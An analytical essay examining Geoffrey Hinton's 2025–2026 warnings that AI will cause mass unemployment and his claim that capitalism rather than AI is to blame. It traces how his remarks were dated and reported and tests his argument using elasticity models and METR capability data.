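# Geoffrey Hinton's prediction of mass unemployment from AI, and his claim that capitalism is to blame

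## What Hinton said, and when

Geoffrey Hinton is a British computer scientist who spent about fifty years working on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. Today's AI systems grew out of that work. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (University of Toronto) lists him as a professor emeritus and credits his 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics to his foundational work on AI. He also holds the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He joined Google in 2013 and left in 2023, and *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) dates his public campaign of warnings to that departure. Hinton says he left because he was 75, found programming harder than before, and wanted to retire, though reporters often write that he resigned to speak freely.

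In September 2025 Hinton told the Financial Times that AI would "create massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". He added: "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." Newspapers in several countries picked up the remarks, largely because they came from a founder of the field who had recently worked for one of its biggest companies. Politicians listen to him too. He addressed an AI briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026, as Ma (2026) noted in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. His authority is strongest on what AI systems can do and how fast they improve. He has no special standing in labour economics, which deals with how many workers employers would then dismiss and whether those workers would find other jobs.

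### The date of the interview

People often give the wrong date for the interview, which appeared in the first days of September 2025. Ma (2025) reported it for the business magazine Fortune on 6 September in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*. Business Today's *AI will drive profits but wipe out jobs, warns godfather of AI* (2025) used the same central quotation on 7 September. Fortune's Chinese site published Ma's article in Chinese and English on 9 September as *“AI教父”:AI会令企业利润激增,但也会造成大规模失业* (Ma, 2025).

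Fortune republished the story on 12 January 2026 as *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026), with the same headline and quotations. A line at the bottom gives the original date, 6 September 2025. The September link now opens the January version, so readers looking for the original see the date "January 12, 2026".

Fortune made only light edits. It added "last year" and "in September" to Hinton's remarks, which is enough for a careful reader to date them. But Ma had also written in September, after describing a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that layoffs "are expected to rise in the coming months". The January version keeps that clause unchanged, so the coming months seem to start in 2026.

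Fortune has done the same with at least two other Hinton stories. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) is dated 21 March 2026 but goes back to an interview published on 15 August 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026), published on 16 August 2026, reworks *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025), from 4 December 2025. On 17 August 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported "new warnings" from Hinton in *«عراب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يحذر* (Al Bayan, 2026). New headlines in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that Hinton had said anything new.

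### The statements in order

He also talked about jobs before and after the Financial Times interview. The fullest record is The Singju Post's transcript of the earliest occasion, an episode of the podcast The Diary of a CEO. Most of the later ones are recorded in press reports that quote a few sentences. *'Godfather of AI' says tech giants can't profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) covers an interview on Bloomberg television, and *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* (Ma, 2025) covers one on CNN. *Geoffrey Hinton* (Stellar Moments, 2026) is a third-party summary, with quotations, of his appearance on the BBC programme Newsnight.

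The sources for the autumn of 2026 are weaker. *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, condenses a 55-minute podcast and mixes Hinton's opinions with the compiler's. Sina Finance's *辛顿说失业是AI巨头赚钱的副作用，这是真的吗？* (2026) relays a report by the technology site InfoQ and ends with a notice that an AI wrote the text.

| Date | Occasion | Hinton on jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | The Diary of a CEO | Huge job displacement is "definitely more probable than not" and is "beginning to happen already" | The Singju Post |
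| 15 August 2025 (published) | Fortune | "Short-term profits" drive AI research at the companies; nothing on the number of jobs | Rogelberg |
| Early September 2025 | Financial Times | AI will bring "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits" | Ma, 6 September 2025 |
| 31 October 2025 | Bloomberg, Wall Street Week | To make money from AI, "you're going to have to replace human labor" | Ma, 1 November 2025 |
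| November 2025 | Georgetown University, with Senator Bernie Sanders | Massive unemployment "seems very likely to a large number of people" | Fore |
| 28 December 2025 | CNN, State of the Union | In 2026 AI will have "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs" | Ma, 28 December 2025 |
| January 2026 | BBC Newsnight | AI companies "have to replace jobs to make that money back" | Stellar Moments |
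| 6 October 2026 | Smart Girl Dumb Questions podcast | Well-defined digital tasks, such as junior programming, go first (summary, not a quotation) | Huxiu |
| 25 November 2026 (reported) | InfoQ report | AI leaders do not intend mass unemployment; it is an unintended result of their pursuit of profit (paraphrase) | Sina Finance |

Hinton used the phrase "massive unemployment" in the Financial Times and at Georgetown. Elsewhere he mostly speaks of workers being displaced or replaced, which does not add to unemployment if those workers find other jobs. He expects displacement to lead to mass unemployment because he thinks AI will create far fewer jobs than it removes.

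The Georgetown sentence, from November, is also softer than the September one, in which Hinton said flatly what was "going to" happen. At Georgetown he described what seems likely to many people and left listeners to infer that he agreed. His CNN remark is about what AI will be able to do. Employers may take years to hand a job over to an AI system that can do it, so the prediction for 2026 could come true with employment unchanged.

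### Hinton's words and the reporters' words

Ma's article for Fortune is the version most people have read. It combines quotations from the Financial Times interview with older remarks by Hinton and Ma's own reporting on the labour market. Hinton's comments on unemployment, profits and capitalism come from the interview, as do his short dismissal of universal basic income and his forecast that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers".

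Ma wrote the sentence on young workers, which reads in part, "evidence is mounting that AI is shrinking opportunities, especially at the entry level". It is not in quotation marks or attributed to Hinton. Ma used almost the same words in the articles on the Bloomberg and CNN interviews, so the phrase comes from the magazine's ongoing coverage of AI and work. Business Today, which reported on the Financial Times interview separately, also quotes nothing from Hinton on entry-level jobs.

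When Hinton names occupations, he picks them by the kind of work. In the June podcast he said that paralegals would not be needed for very long and that he would be "terrified" if he worked in a call centre. Goreja reported the same two examples in *Automation will replace white-collar jobs; manual trades safe*, for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Hinton's general term for such work is "mundane intellectual labour", meaning routine mental work such as answering complaints or preparing legal papers. On CNN he added software engineering, where he thought projects would soon need very few people. Many beginners do these jobs, as do people with twenty years of experience.

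Hinton has come close to making the entry-level claim once in a full transcript. Asked in June 2025 when mass displacement would arrive, he mentioned an article in The Atlantic about graduates struggling to find work, and said that "part of that may be" employers already using AI for the jobs the graduates would have got. He offered this as a guess about someone else's reporting. He may have made a firmer claim on the October 2026 podcast, since Huxiu's summary mentions junior programming, but it is unclear from the summary whose example that was.

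Press reports also changed what Hinton said about healthcare. According to Ma's article, he had said that healthcare is "the one industry that will be safe". The original remark comes from the June podcast, and by the next day, 17 June, Fortune (2025) had presented it as a prediction about one safe industry. In The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton calls healthcare "much more elastic" than other work, because if doctors became five times as efficient, people would want five times as much care. He gives it as an example of a job in which greater efficiency need not mean fewer workers. He adds that most jobs are not like that, but he never says healthcare is the only one that is. He also recommends plumbing, because he expects machines to take a long time to match human hands.

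Fore's summary of the August 2025 interview, written a few months later, also went beyond what Hinton said in it. Hinton told Rogelberg that, for the owners of AI companies, short-term profits drive the research. Fore wrote that the profit motive was "fueling a push to replace human workers". Hinton has said this elsewhere, but not in Rogelberg's article.

### What Hinton says he does not know

In his quoted remarks, Hinton gives no figure for unemployment and no year by which it will be massive. The numbers that appear next to his name come from other people. Alleyne (2025), in *A Stark Warning*, wrote for the technology site eWeek that Hinton had predicted the loss of millions of jobs by 2026, but the quotations from the CNN interview contain no such number. Fore's article includes Sanders's estimate, based partly on answers from ChatGPT, that automation could displace nearly 100 million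 American jobs. It also includes a warning from Senator Mark Warner that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% within two or three years.

Hinton openly doubts forecasts of this kind. In the interview that produced the headline, he said that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly". He added that AI might turn out amazingly good or amazingly bad, and that "we can make guesses". At Georgetown he compared the future of AI to driving in fog, where the driver sees clearly for 100 yards and nothing at 200. He thought people could see a year or two ahead, but that "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen".

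Hinton's "silly" remark is hard to reconcile with "It's going to create massive unemployment". On the most charitable reading, the remark was aimed at confident stories about where AI eventually leads, and the job forecast was a guess. The June podcast supports that reading. Asked directly about probability, Hinton answered "more probable than not", which means a probability above one half and is much less certain than the headline claim. He was also answering a question about "huge job displacement", the interviewer's phrase, which may or may not mean unemployment.

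In October 2026, Hinton responded in the Guardian to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton said that he was not predicting anything specific. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) shows that he was referring to his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. He neither withdrew nor confirmed his forecast about jobs.

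In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would read all medical scans within five years, and he later admitted to Newsnight that he had been off by a factor of two, perhaps three. Unlike that prediction, his forecast of mass unemployment has no date by which others could check it. If the unemployment rate stays low for another three years, a defender can still say that the losses have not arrived yet.

### Two measures

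Hinton gave no threshold for mass unemployment, so checking his forecast requires setting one. Here, mass unemployment means an unemployment rate of 10% or more that lasts longer than an ordinary recession. The duration matters because a bad recession can push the rate that high for some months without AI.

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is out of work:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

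Someone counts as unemployed only if they have no job, are available to start one and have recently looked for one. In a town with 190 people in work and 10 looking, the unemployment rate is 5%. If ten of the 190 lose their jobs to AI and all ten start looking, the rate doubles to 10%. If the ten stop looking, they leave the labour force, and the rate is 10 out of 190, or about 5.3%. A paralegal who loses a post and becomes a bartender still counts as employed. AI can therefore do a good deal of harm that the unemployment rate does not measure, and a low rate does not prove that AI has displaced nobody.

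The other half of Hinton's sentence, the huge rise in profits, needs a different measure. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits:

labour share = pay and benefits ÷ national income

Most of the income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of capital, as profits, interest and rent. Suppose a country earns 100 and pays its workers 60, a labour share of 60%. AI then raises income to 120, while everyone keeps their job and their current pay. The labour share drops to 50% and the owners' income rises from 40 to 60. So the profits Hinton predicts could arrive without the unemployment. His claim that AI will make "most people poorer" would not follow from a falling labour share either, because the workers in this example earn the same as before.

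## Hinton's argument that AI will cause mass unemployment

Hinton has not set out his argument in one place. Most of it comes from a few minutes of the June 2025 podcast, and he added the part about investors that autumn, on Bloomberg television and at Georgetown. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Machines replaced muscle, and AI is now replacing mundane intellectual labour.
2. Where AI cannot do a whole job, it still lets one person do the work of several.
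3. Most work does not expand much when it gets cheaper, so employers will need fewer people to do it.
4. New jobs will be too few to make up the difference, because AI will be able to do most of those as well.
5. Companies are spending so much on AI that they can recover the money only by selling replacements for workers.

The first four steps lead to mass unemployment only if all of them are true. The fifth, about motive, gives a reason to expect companies to push to replace workers with AI, but the rest of the argument could hold without it.

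### Cash machines and digging machines

Hinton thinks AI is closer to the machines of the Industrial Revolution than to the cash machine, which people who doubt that technology destroys jobs often bring up. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that many bank tellers kept their jobs when cash machines arrived and "just got to do more interesting things". But nobody can make a living digging ditches by hand now, because a machine digs them so much better.

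The two cases differ in how much of the job the machine takes. A cash machine took over one of a teller's tasks, handing out notes, but the teller could still open accounts and deal with problems. A ditch-digger had only muscle to sell, so once a machine supplied that more cheaply, nothing remained of the job. Hinton puts clerks and paralegals in the ditch-digger's position. He told the podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, that routine thinking is now "like having strong muscles and it's not worth much anymore".

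This comparison alone does not show that AI will cause mass unemployment. Digging machines ended an occupation, but people found other work, much of it mental. Hinton replies that workers will have fewer alternatives this time. He argues that if AI takes over routine thinking, the remaining work will require either unusual skill or manual labor. He adds that "maybe for a while, some kinds of creativity" will remain too.

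Even those remaining jobs would disappear with superintelligence, AI that is better than people at almost everything. In June 2025 Hinton guessed that it was 10 to 20 years away, but said it could be 50. His argument is much stronger if superintelligence arrives, because displaced workers could then offer employers very little that a machine couldn't do better. If AI can do only routine office work, plenty of manual and personal work will remain. The argument then depends on how many displaced office workers could move into those jobs, which Hinton has not estimated.

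### The niece who answers complaints

Hinton's best example of one person doing the work of several is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to spend 25 minutes reading each complaint, thinking about how to reply and writing the letter. Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot, which drafts the reply. She checks the draft, occasionally tells the chatbot to revise it, and finishes in five minutes. She can therefore answer five times as many letters.

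If the health service receives 960 complaints a day and its staff work eight-hour days, it needs 50 people to answer them at 25 minutes a letter, but only 10 at five minutes. Hinton uses a larger ratio elsewhere in the podcast, where he imagines one person with an AI assistant doing what ten people did before. When Bartlett brought up the common saying that AI won't take your job but a human using AI will, Hinton agreed, but said that for many jobs this still means far fewer people.

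The example suits Hinton's argument unusually well because a health service needs to write only as many replies as it gets complaints, and it has no reason to want more of either. Most businesses, by contrast, would be glad to sell more of what they make. Hinton also doesn't say that the health service dismissed anyone. He infers from the time his niece saves that it will need fewer people, but her managers could have used that time to clear a backlog or telephone patients. The story is decent, if second-hand, evidence that AI can make a clerk five times as productive, but it doesn't yet show that anyone has lost a job.

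### When cheaper work means fewer workers

Whether higher productivity reduces employment depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand (*e*), the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by a factor *A*. Each unit of output then takes 1/*A* as much labour as before. If wages stay the same and labour is the only cost, the price can fall to 1/*A* of its old level. With a constant elasticity, customers respond by buying *A*^*e* times as much. Employment is the quantity produced multiplied by the labour in each unit, so it changes by this factor:

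employment after ÷ employment before = *A*^*e* × 1/*A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

| Elasticity (*e*) | Quantity bought, *A* = 5 | Employment, *A* = 5 | Employment, *A* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 5 times as much | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 times as much | 5 | 10 |

Employment falls if the elasticity is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For the complaint letters, the elasticity is about zero, so four in five of the jobs disappear. In Hinton's healthcare example, doctors provide five times as much care for the same total spending, so the elasticity is exactly 1 and the number of doctors does not change. His claim that most jobs are not like healthcare implies that the elasticity is below 1 for most of the work that AI speeds up. That could well be true, but he cites no measurements, and the elasticity probably varies a great deal between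 occupations.

The formula also rests on assumptions that are rarely true, and several of them make it too optimistic about jobs. It treats labour as the only cost, which it seldom is. If wages make up half the cost of a product and other costs stay the same, a fivefold rise in productivity lowers the price by 40%, not the 80% the formula assumes. Employment then drops to about 0.56 of its old level even with an elasticity of 2, and the elasticity has to exceed 3 before the industry adds jobs. The formula also assumes that demand keeps growing as prices fall, but customers who would buy twice as much at a slightly lower price may have no use for 25 times as much at any price. If a company doesn't pass its savings on to customers, they buy no more than before, and employment falls to 0.20 of its old level whatever the elasticity. Finally, the formula assumes that every unit still takes some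 human work, and once AI can do all of it, extra demand no longer creates jobs.

Assuming a fixed wage, on the other hand, overstates unemployment. If displaced workers accept lower pay, prices can fall further and employers will keep more people. Fewer workers would then be unemployed, but many would be poorer.

### From one industry to the whole economy

A formula for one industry cannot show what happens to total employment. Under its assumptions, total spending on the product changes by the same factor as employment, so when four-fifths of the jobs answering complaints go, four-fifths of the money spent on that work becomes available for other uses. The health service in the example saves 40 salaries and could spend the money on nurses. Jobs appear elsewhere if customers and employers spend their savings on things that people make or do, but may not if they spend them on things that AI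 makes.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that AI will create too few new jobs. If AI can do all routine mental work, Hinton asked Bartlett, "what new jobs is it going to create?" He argued that a person would have to be very skilled to do something AI could not. Fore reported that at Georgetown, Hinton granted that there would be some new jobs but did not expect them to come close to the number lost. He was more cautious on Bloomberg, where, according to Ma, he said only that it was unclear to him whether AI would create jobs as earlier technologies did.

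Hinton's reasoning holds for new office jobs but is much weaker for existing jobs that AI cannot yet do, such as nursing or building work. These could grow if people spend money saved elsewhere on them. Many economists would also dispute that people become unemployable wherever a machine outperforms them.

An example with invented numbers shows what mass unemployment would require. Take a labour force of 100 people, of whom 95 have jobs and 5 are looking. Suppose that 20 of the 95 do routine mental work, that AI makes them five times as productive, and that the elasticity is 0.5. The 20 jobs fall to nine. If the 11 displaced people all keep looking for work and find none, unemployment rises to 16%. If six of them find other jobs, it rises to 10%, just at the threshold for mass unemployment.

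Hinton's argument is far more persuasive if AI improves quickly. If 11 jobs were lost over twenty years, the loss could happen largely through retirement, with young people choosing other careers. If they were lost over three years, many people would be out of work at once and competing for the same openings.

### How fast AI is improving

According to Ma, Hinton said on CNN in December 2025 that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. He thought that in a few years AI would handle software tasks that take a person a month.

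The seven-month figure matches research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR (2026) gives the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 as 196 days. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, and time skilled people doing them. They then test AI models on the same tasks and calculate the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

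Progress has since been faster than Hinton said. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The horizon grows tenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven. Hinton's month-long software task is about 165 hours of full-time work. Starting from 27 hours, AI would reach that length in about nine months at the faster pace and about eighteen at the slower one. Both are well within his "few years", provided the trend continues.

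The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of ten hours might really be about four, or 23. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would affect the doubling time too.

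### Why a completed task is not a lost job

METR's chart does not show that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people share it as a sign of this. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace and that its tasks come only from programming and AI research, so it does not cover the work of paralegals or call-centre workers.

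Even within AI research, models perform unevenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays some results from METR's November update, which included tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in code and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

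AI also performs worse at work than on tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. A success rate just under half suggests a horizon of roughly two to four hours in OpenAI's daily work, about a tenth of METR's highest figure, though the tasks are different.

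Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison using a stricter standard, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend would predict. This is a serious objection to using METR's horizons as a forecast for the workplace, but it does not show that AI has stopped improving there.

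In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's researchers still have jobs. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. A job usually contains many tasks, and someone has to choose them, explain them and take responsibility for the result.

Reliability matters as well, and the niece's letters show how much. Suppose the chatbot writes a usable letter with probability *s*, and that she spends five minutes checking each draft and writes the letter herself when the draft is no good:

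average minutes per letter = 5 + 25 × (1 − *s*)

If the chatbot succeeds half the time, the success rate METR uses for its time horizons, a letter takes 17.5 minutes on average and she is only 1.4 times as productive as before. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the average falls to 7.5 minutes and she is 3.3 times as productive. She becomes five times as productive only if the chatbot never fails.

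This is less reassuring for workers in call centres and complaints departments than for software engineers. Call-centre and complaints work consists largely of short tasks, and a model that completes half of all day-long tasks should complete nearly all of the short ones of the same kind. Hinton picked the occupations in which doing the individual tasks probably comes closest to doing the whole job. Even so, employers still have to buy the system, fit it into their work and decide whether to cut staff.

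### The bet on replacing workers

The last step in Hinton's argument concerns how AI companies can recoup their investments. Asked on Bloomberg in October 2025 whether those investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he said, "I believe that it can't." According to Ma's report, Bloomberg expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to raise their capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in the next financial year. OpenAI had announced infrastructure deals worth $1 trillion. Hinton argued that one way to earn back such sums was to charge fees for chatbots, and that the obvious other way was to sell employers something cheaper than workers.

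Hinton's point is plausible, but "can't" is too strong. As a rough calculation, an AI company that charged $20,000 a year for a system that replaces one worker would have to replace 21 million workers to take in $420 billion a year. It could take in the same amount by charging $4,200 a year for each of 100 million workers who keep their jobs and get more done, and employers would pay that if the extra output were worth more than the fee. Some of the spending also supports businesses such as advertising and cloud computing, which earn money without replacing anybody's staff. At Georgetown a few weeks later, Hinton called the sale of cheaper labour "one of the main sources" of the money, which is easier to defend.

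Investors can also be wrong. Hinton himself describes their spending as a bet, which shows what they hope for but does not ensure that AI can do the work or that employers will buy it. The bank HSBC, whose estimates Fore cites, did not expect OpenAI to make a profit before 2030 and thought it might need more than $207 billion to support its growth. If customers never pay enough to cover such costs, the companies and their lenders will take the losses, and the workers whom AI was supposed to replace may keep their jobs. A collapse in AI investment could still cause a recession and put people out of work, but that unemployment would result from AI earning too little, whereas Hinton predicts unemployment from AI replacing workers.

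## Hinton's argument that capitalism is to blame

In a short passage of the Financial Times interview, quoted by Fortune (2025), Hinton predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers, which will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". He ends the passage by blaming the capitalist system rather than AI, without explaining why.

He gave some reasons in two other interviews. In June 2025, Bartlett asked him whether AI would worsen inequality. Hinton replied, in The Singju Post's transcript, that "in a society which shared out things fairly" a big increase in productivity should benefit everybody. As things stood, he expected the people replaced by AI to lose and the companies supplying and using it to gain. In October, Bloomberg asked whether he would go back in time and stop AI. He said he did not know, since higher productivity in many industries "should be good".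 According to Ma's report, he said the problem lay in "how we organize society".

The Financial Times remark runs together three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because doing so is profitable.
2. The gains go to owners, because they own the AI systems and the companies that use them.
3. The same technology would do no such harm in a society with different economic arrangements.

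### What Hinton wants to change

Hinton wants capitalism to be regulated rather than abolished. He told Bartlett that it had "done very well for us" but needed strong regulation, so that companies could increase their profits only by doing things that were good for people in general. He thought that Google Search had needed no regulation, because it made money by helping people find information, but that YouTube needed it, because it earned more from advertising by showing people increasingly extreme videos.

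It is harder to see how such a rule would apply to jobs. A company that halves its staff and its prices helps its customers and hurts the people it dismisses, and Hinton has not said how a regulator should weigh the benefit against the harm. When Bartlett mentioned that the International Monetary Fund wanted policies to prevent mass disruption of work, Hinton asked whether it had said what those policies should be. He said it was "not obvious what to do about it".

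Hinton's remarks about companies in 2026 were mainly about safety. In November he told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI understood the risks of AI but did not care about them and would rather make money, according to a Chinese translation on the news site Sina. International Business Times' *A Pioneer In AI is Wondering Whether Humanity Might Be Better Off* (2026) summarised the same complaint in English. In June 2025 he had told Bartlett that Musk had "no moral compass" and that he suspected Altman of playing down the dangers for money and power. But when Bartlett suggested that "we almost can't blame the company" for seeking profit, Hinton called for better rules.

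In the Guardian interview, Hinton also proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Before releasing a model, AI companies would have to give the agency statistical evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms. Hinton did not say whether lost jobs would count as a harm. If they did, the agency would need to forecast a model's effect on employment, and Hinton doubts that anyone can predict more than a year or two ahead.

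### Replacing workers because it pays

For the first claim to be true, AI must cost less than the staff who do the work now, even after adding the cost of checking its output, and companies must choose the cheaper option. Hinton argues mainly for the second condition. He told Bartlett that companies were "legally obliged" to seek as much profit as they could.

This overstates the law, at least in the United States. In Burwell v. Hobby Lobby (2014), the Supreme Court observed that corporate law does not require businesses to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. Hinton himself says Anthropic "worries more about safety than the other companies" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).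 But Anthropic has also committed $1 trillion to infrastructure and has yet to make a net profit, so it needs paying customers as much as its rivals do.

Competition can push companies to cut staff even without any legal duty. Suppose an office employs ten people at $40,000 a year each and sells their work for $400,000 a year. An AI system costing $50,000 a year doubles what each person can do, so five people could do all the work. An owner who dismisses the other five saves $150,000 a year.

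If the ten workers owned the office, they could all stay, work half the hours and take home $35,000 each. But a rival that dismissed half its staff could sell the same work for $250,000. If the ten matched that price, they would have only $20,000 each. They would lose half their income even though they have no outside shareholders to satisfy. A law that applied to both offices, such as a limit on working hours, might protect them.

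Organisations without a profit motive also have reasons to save labour. A state-run health service with a fixed budget has a reason to employ fewer people to answer complaints, because it can spend the savings on treatment. Hinton's first claim plausibly describes how companies behave, but the example of his niece would apply almost as well without capitalism.

### Who keeps the savings

In the office example, the owner keeps the $150,000 only while customers still pay $400,000. If a rival forces the price down to $250,000, the customers get all of it. Even if the price holds, staff with a strong union might win a share through higher pay, and the government could tax some of the rest. The second claim is therefore true only if the owners of the system can also keep the gains despite competition, pay demands and taxes.

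Hinton asserts that they will, but he has not explained why. He also names two winners, the AI supplier and the company that buys from it, whose interests conflict. If many suppliers offer similar systems, they will have to keep their fees low, and more of the savings will go to employers or their customers. A supplier with no serious competitor could raise its fee from $50,000 towards $200,000, the combined pay of the five people the system replaces, and take nearly all the savings.

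The second claim is therefore more likely to be true if a few companies dominate AI. Hinton worries about this kind of dominance. *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg* (Koopman, 2026) reports that he called Britain's growing dependence on a handful of American technology companies "very dangerous". His prediction that only "a few people" will become much richer also requires that few people own the companies. Pension funds hold shares for millions of workers, so some of the profits would reach ordinary households, though people with large shareholdings would receive far more.

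### Profits, prices and jobs

The earlier formula for employment applies when a company passes its whole cost saving on to customers. To extend it to companies that keep some of the saving as profit, let *t* be the pass-through, the share of the saving that reaches customers. As before, *A* is the factor by which AI multiplies each worker's output, and *e* is the price elasticity of demand.

The price now falls to *A*^(−*t*) of its old level, and customers buy *A*^(*te*) times as much. Each unit still takes 1/*A* as much labour as before, so:

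employment after ÷ employment before = *A*^(*te*) × 1/*A* = *A*^(*te* − 1)

If labour is the only cost and the industry made no profit before AI, the new profit is the quantity sold multiplied by the gap between price and cost:

profit ÷ old wage bill = *A*^(*te*) × (*A*^(−*t*) − *A*^(−1))

The table gives the results when AI makes workers five times as productive.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Pass-through (*t*) | Employment (before = 1) | Profit (old wage bill = 1) |
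|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Any | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When the elasticity is 1, customers spend the same total whatever the price, so every dollar that workers lose becomes profit. Full pass-through keeps every job. If *t* falls to 0.5, only about 45% of the jobs remain, and the other 55% of the old wage bill goes to the owners. This case best fits Hinton's prediction, because the same decision to keep prices up causes both the unemployment and the profits.

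The formula measures pass-through proportionally, so *t* = 0.5 lowers the price to about 45% of its old level. A company that gave customers half the dollar saving would lower the price only to 60%, and a third of the jobs would remain.

With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, more than half the jobs disappear even if companies pass on the whole saving to customers and earn no extra profit. The workers lose their jobs because customers don't want much more of the product, and forcing companies to cut prices further would not help. With an elasticity of 2, an industry that passes on half the saving keeps all its workers and earns more than one that keeps prices unchanged. Profit-seeking is therefore worst for jobs where demand responds little to price, and Hinton thinks most work is like this.

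If the AI supplier's fee uses up most of an employer's saving, the employer has little left to pass on to customers. Prices stay high and jobs disappear, much as they would if the employer had kept the money, but the profit goes to the AI company.

### Would a different society avoid the harm?

Hinton's remark about sharing things fairly is his main support for the third claim. The remark is reasonable in that a country that produces more with the same effort could in principle give everyone more, but the gains have to be large enough to compensate the people who lose. In the office example, the five who leave earned $200,000 between them and the owner saves only $150,000, so even handing over the whole saving would not fully replace their pay. Nobody has to lose money if the office sells more or the five find other useful work, and some people might happily accept $35,000 for half the hours.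 If AI becomes as productive as Hinton expects, there may be plenty to share. He told the Guardian that managing the risks well could bring "radical abundance".

Hinton told Bartlett, however, that many people's sense of who they are depends on their job, and that paying them the same "just to sit around" would hurt their dignity. This weakens his case against capitalism. Fair sharing could prevent most people from becoming poorer, but it would not by itself prevent unemployment, which he also blamed on the capitalist system. To support that claim, he would need to show that another system would keep people in work, perhaps by shortening everyone's hours, or would give them a good life without work. He has done neither, though comparisons between countries with different labour laws and welfare systems provide some evidence.

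A different economic system might not slow AI down much either, so workers might have no more time to adjust. According to Rogelberg, Hinton thinks curiosity drives the researchers, even though profits drive the owners of their companies. He also told Bartlett that competition between countries and between companies was speeding up AI, and that China would not slow down if the United States did. Governments also want AI for weapons, and they still would if they owned every AI company.

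### Why blaming capitalism does not clear AI

Even if all three claims were true, AI could still have played a part. Suppose that mass unemployment happens only if AI can do people's work cheaply and companies profit by letting it. Removing either condition would then prevent the unemployment. The United States was capitalist in the 1990s and did not have mass unemployment, so capitalism alone can't explain why it would happen now. AI alone can't explain it either, because a society could use the same saving of labour to give everybody shorter hours.

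Hinton's more recent remarks support the view that developing AI is itself partly to blame better than his September one does. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing* takes its headline from his November 2026 interview with the Guardian, in which he also listed mass unemployment and a huge gap between rich and poor among the likely results of failing to manage AI's risks. If people might have been better off without AI, then developing it is part of the cause, however badly society shares out the gains.

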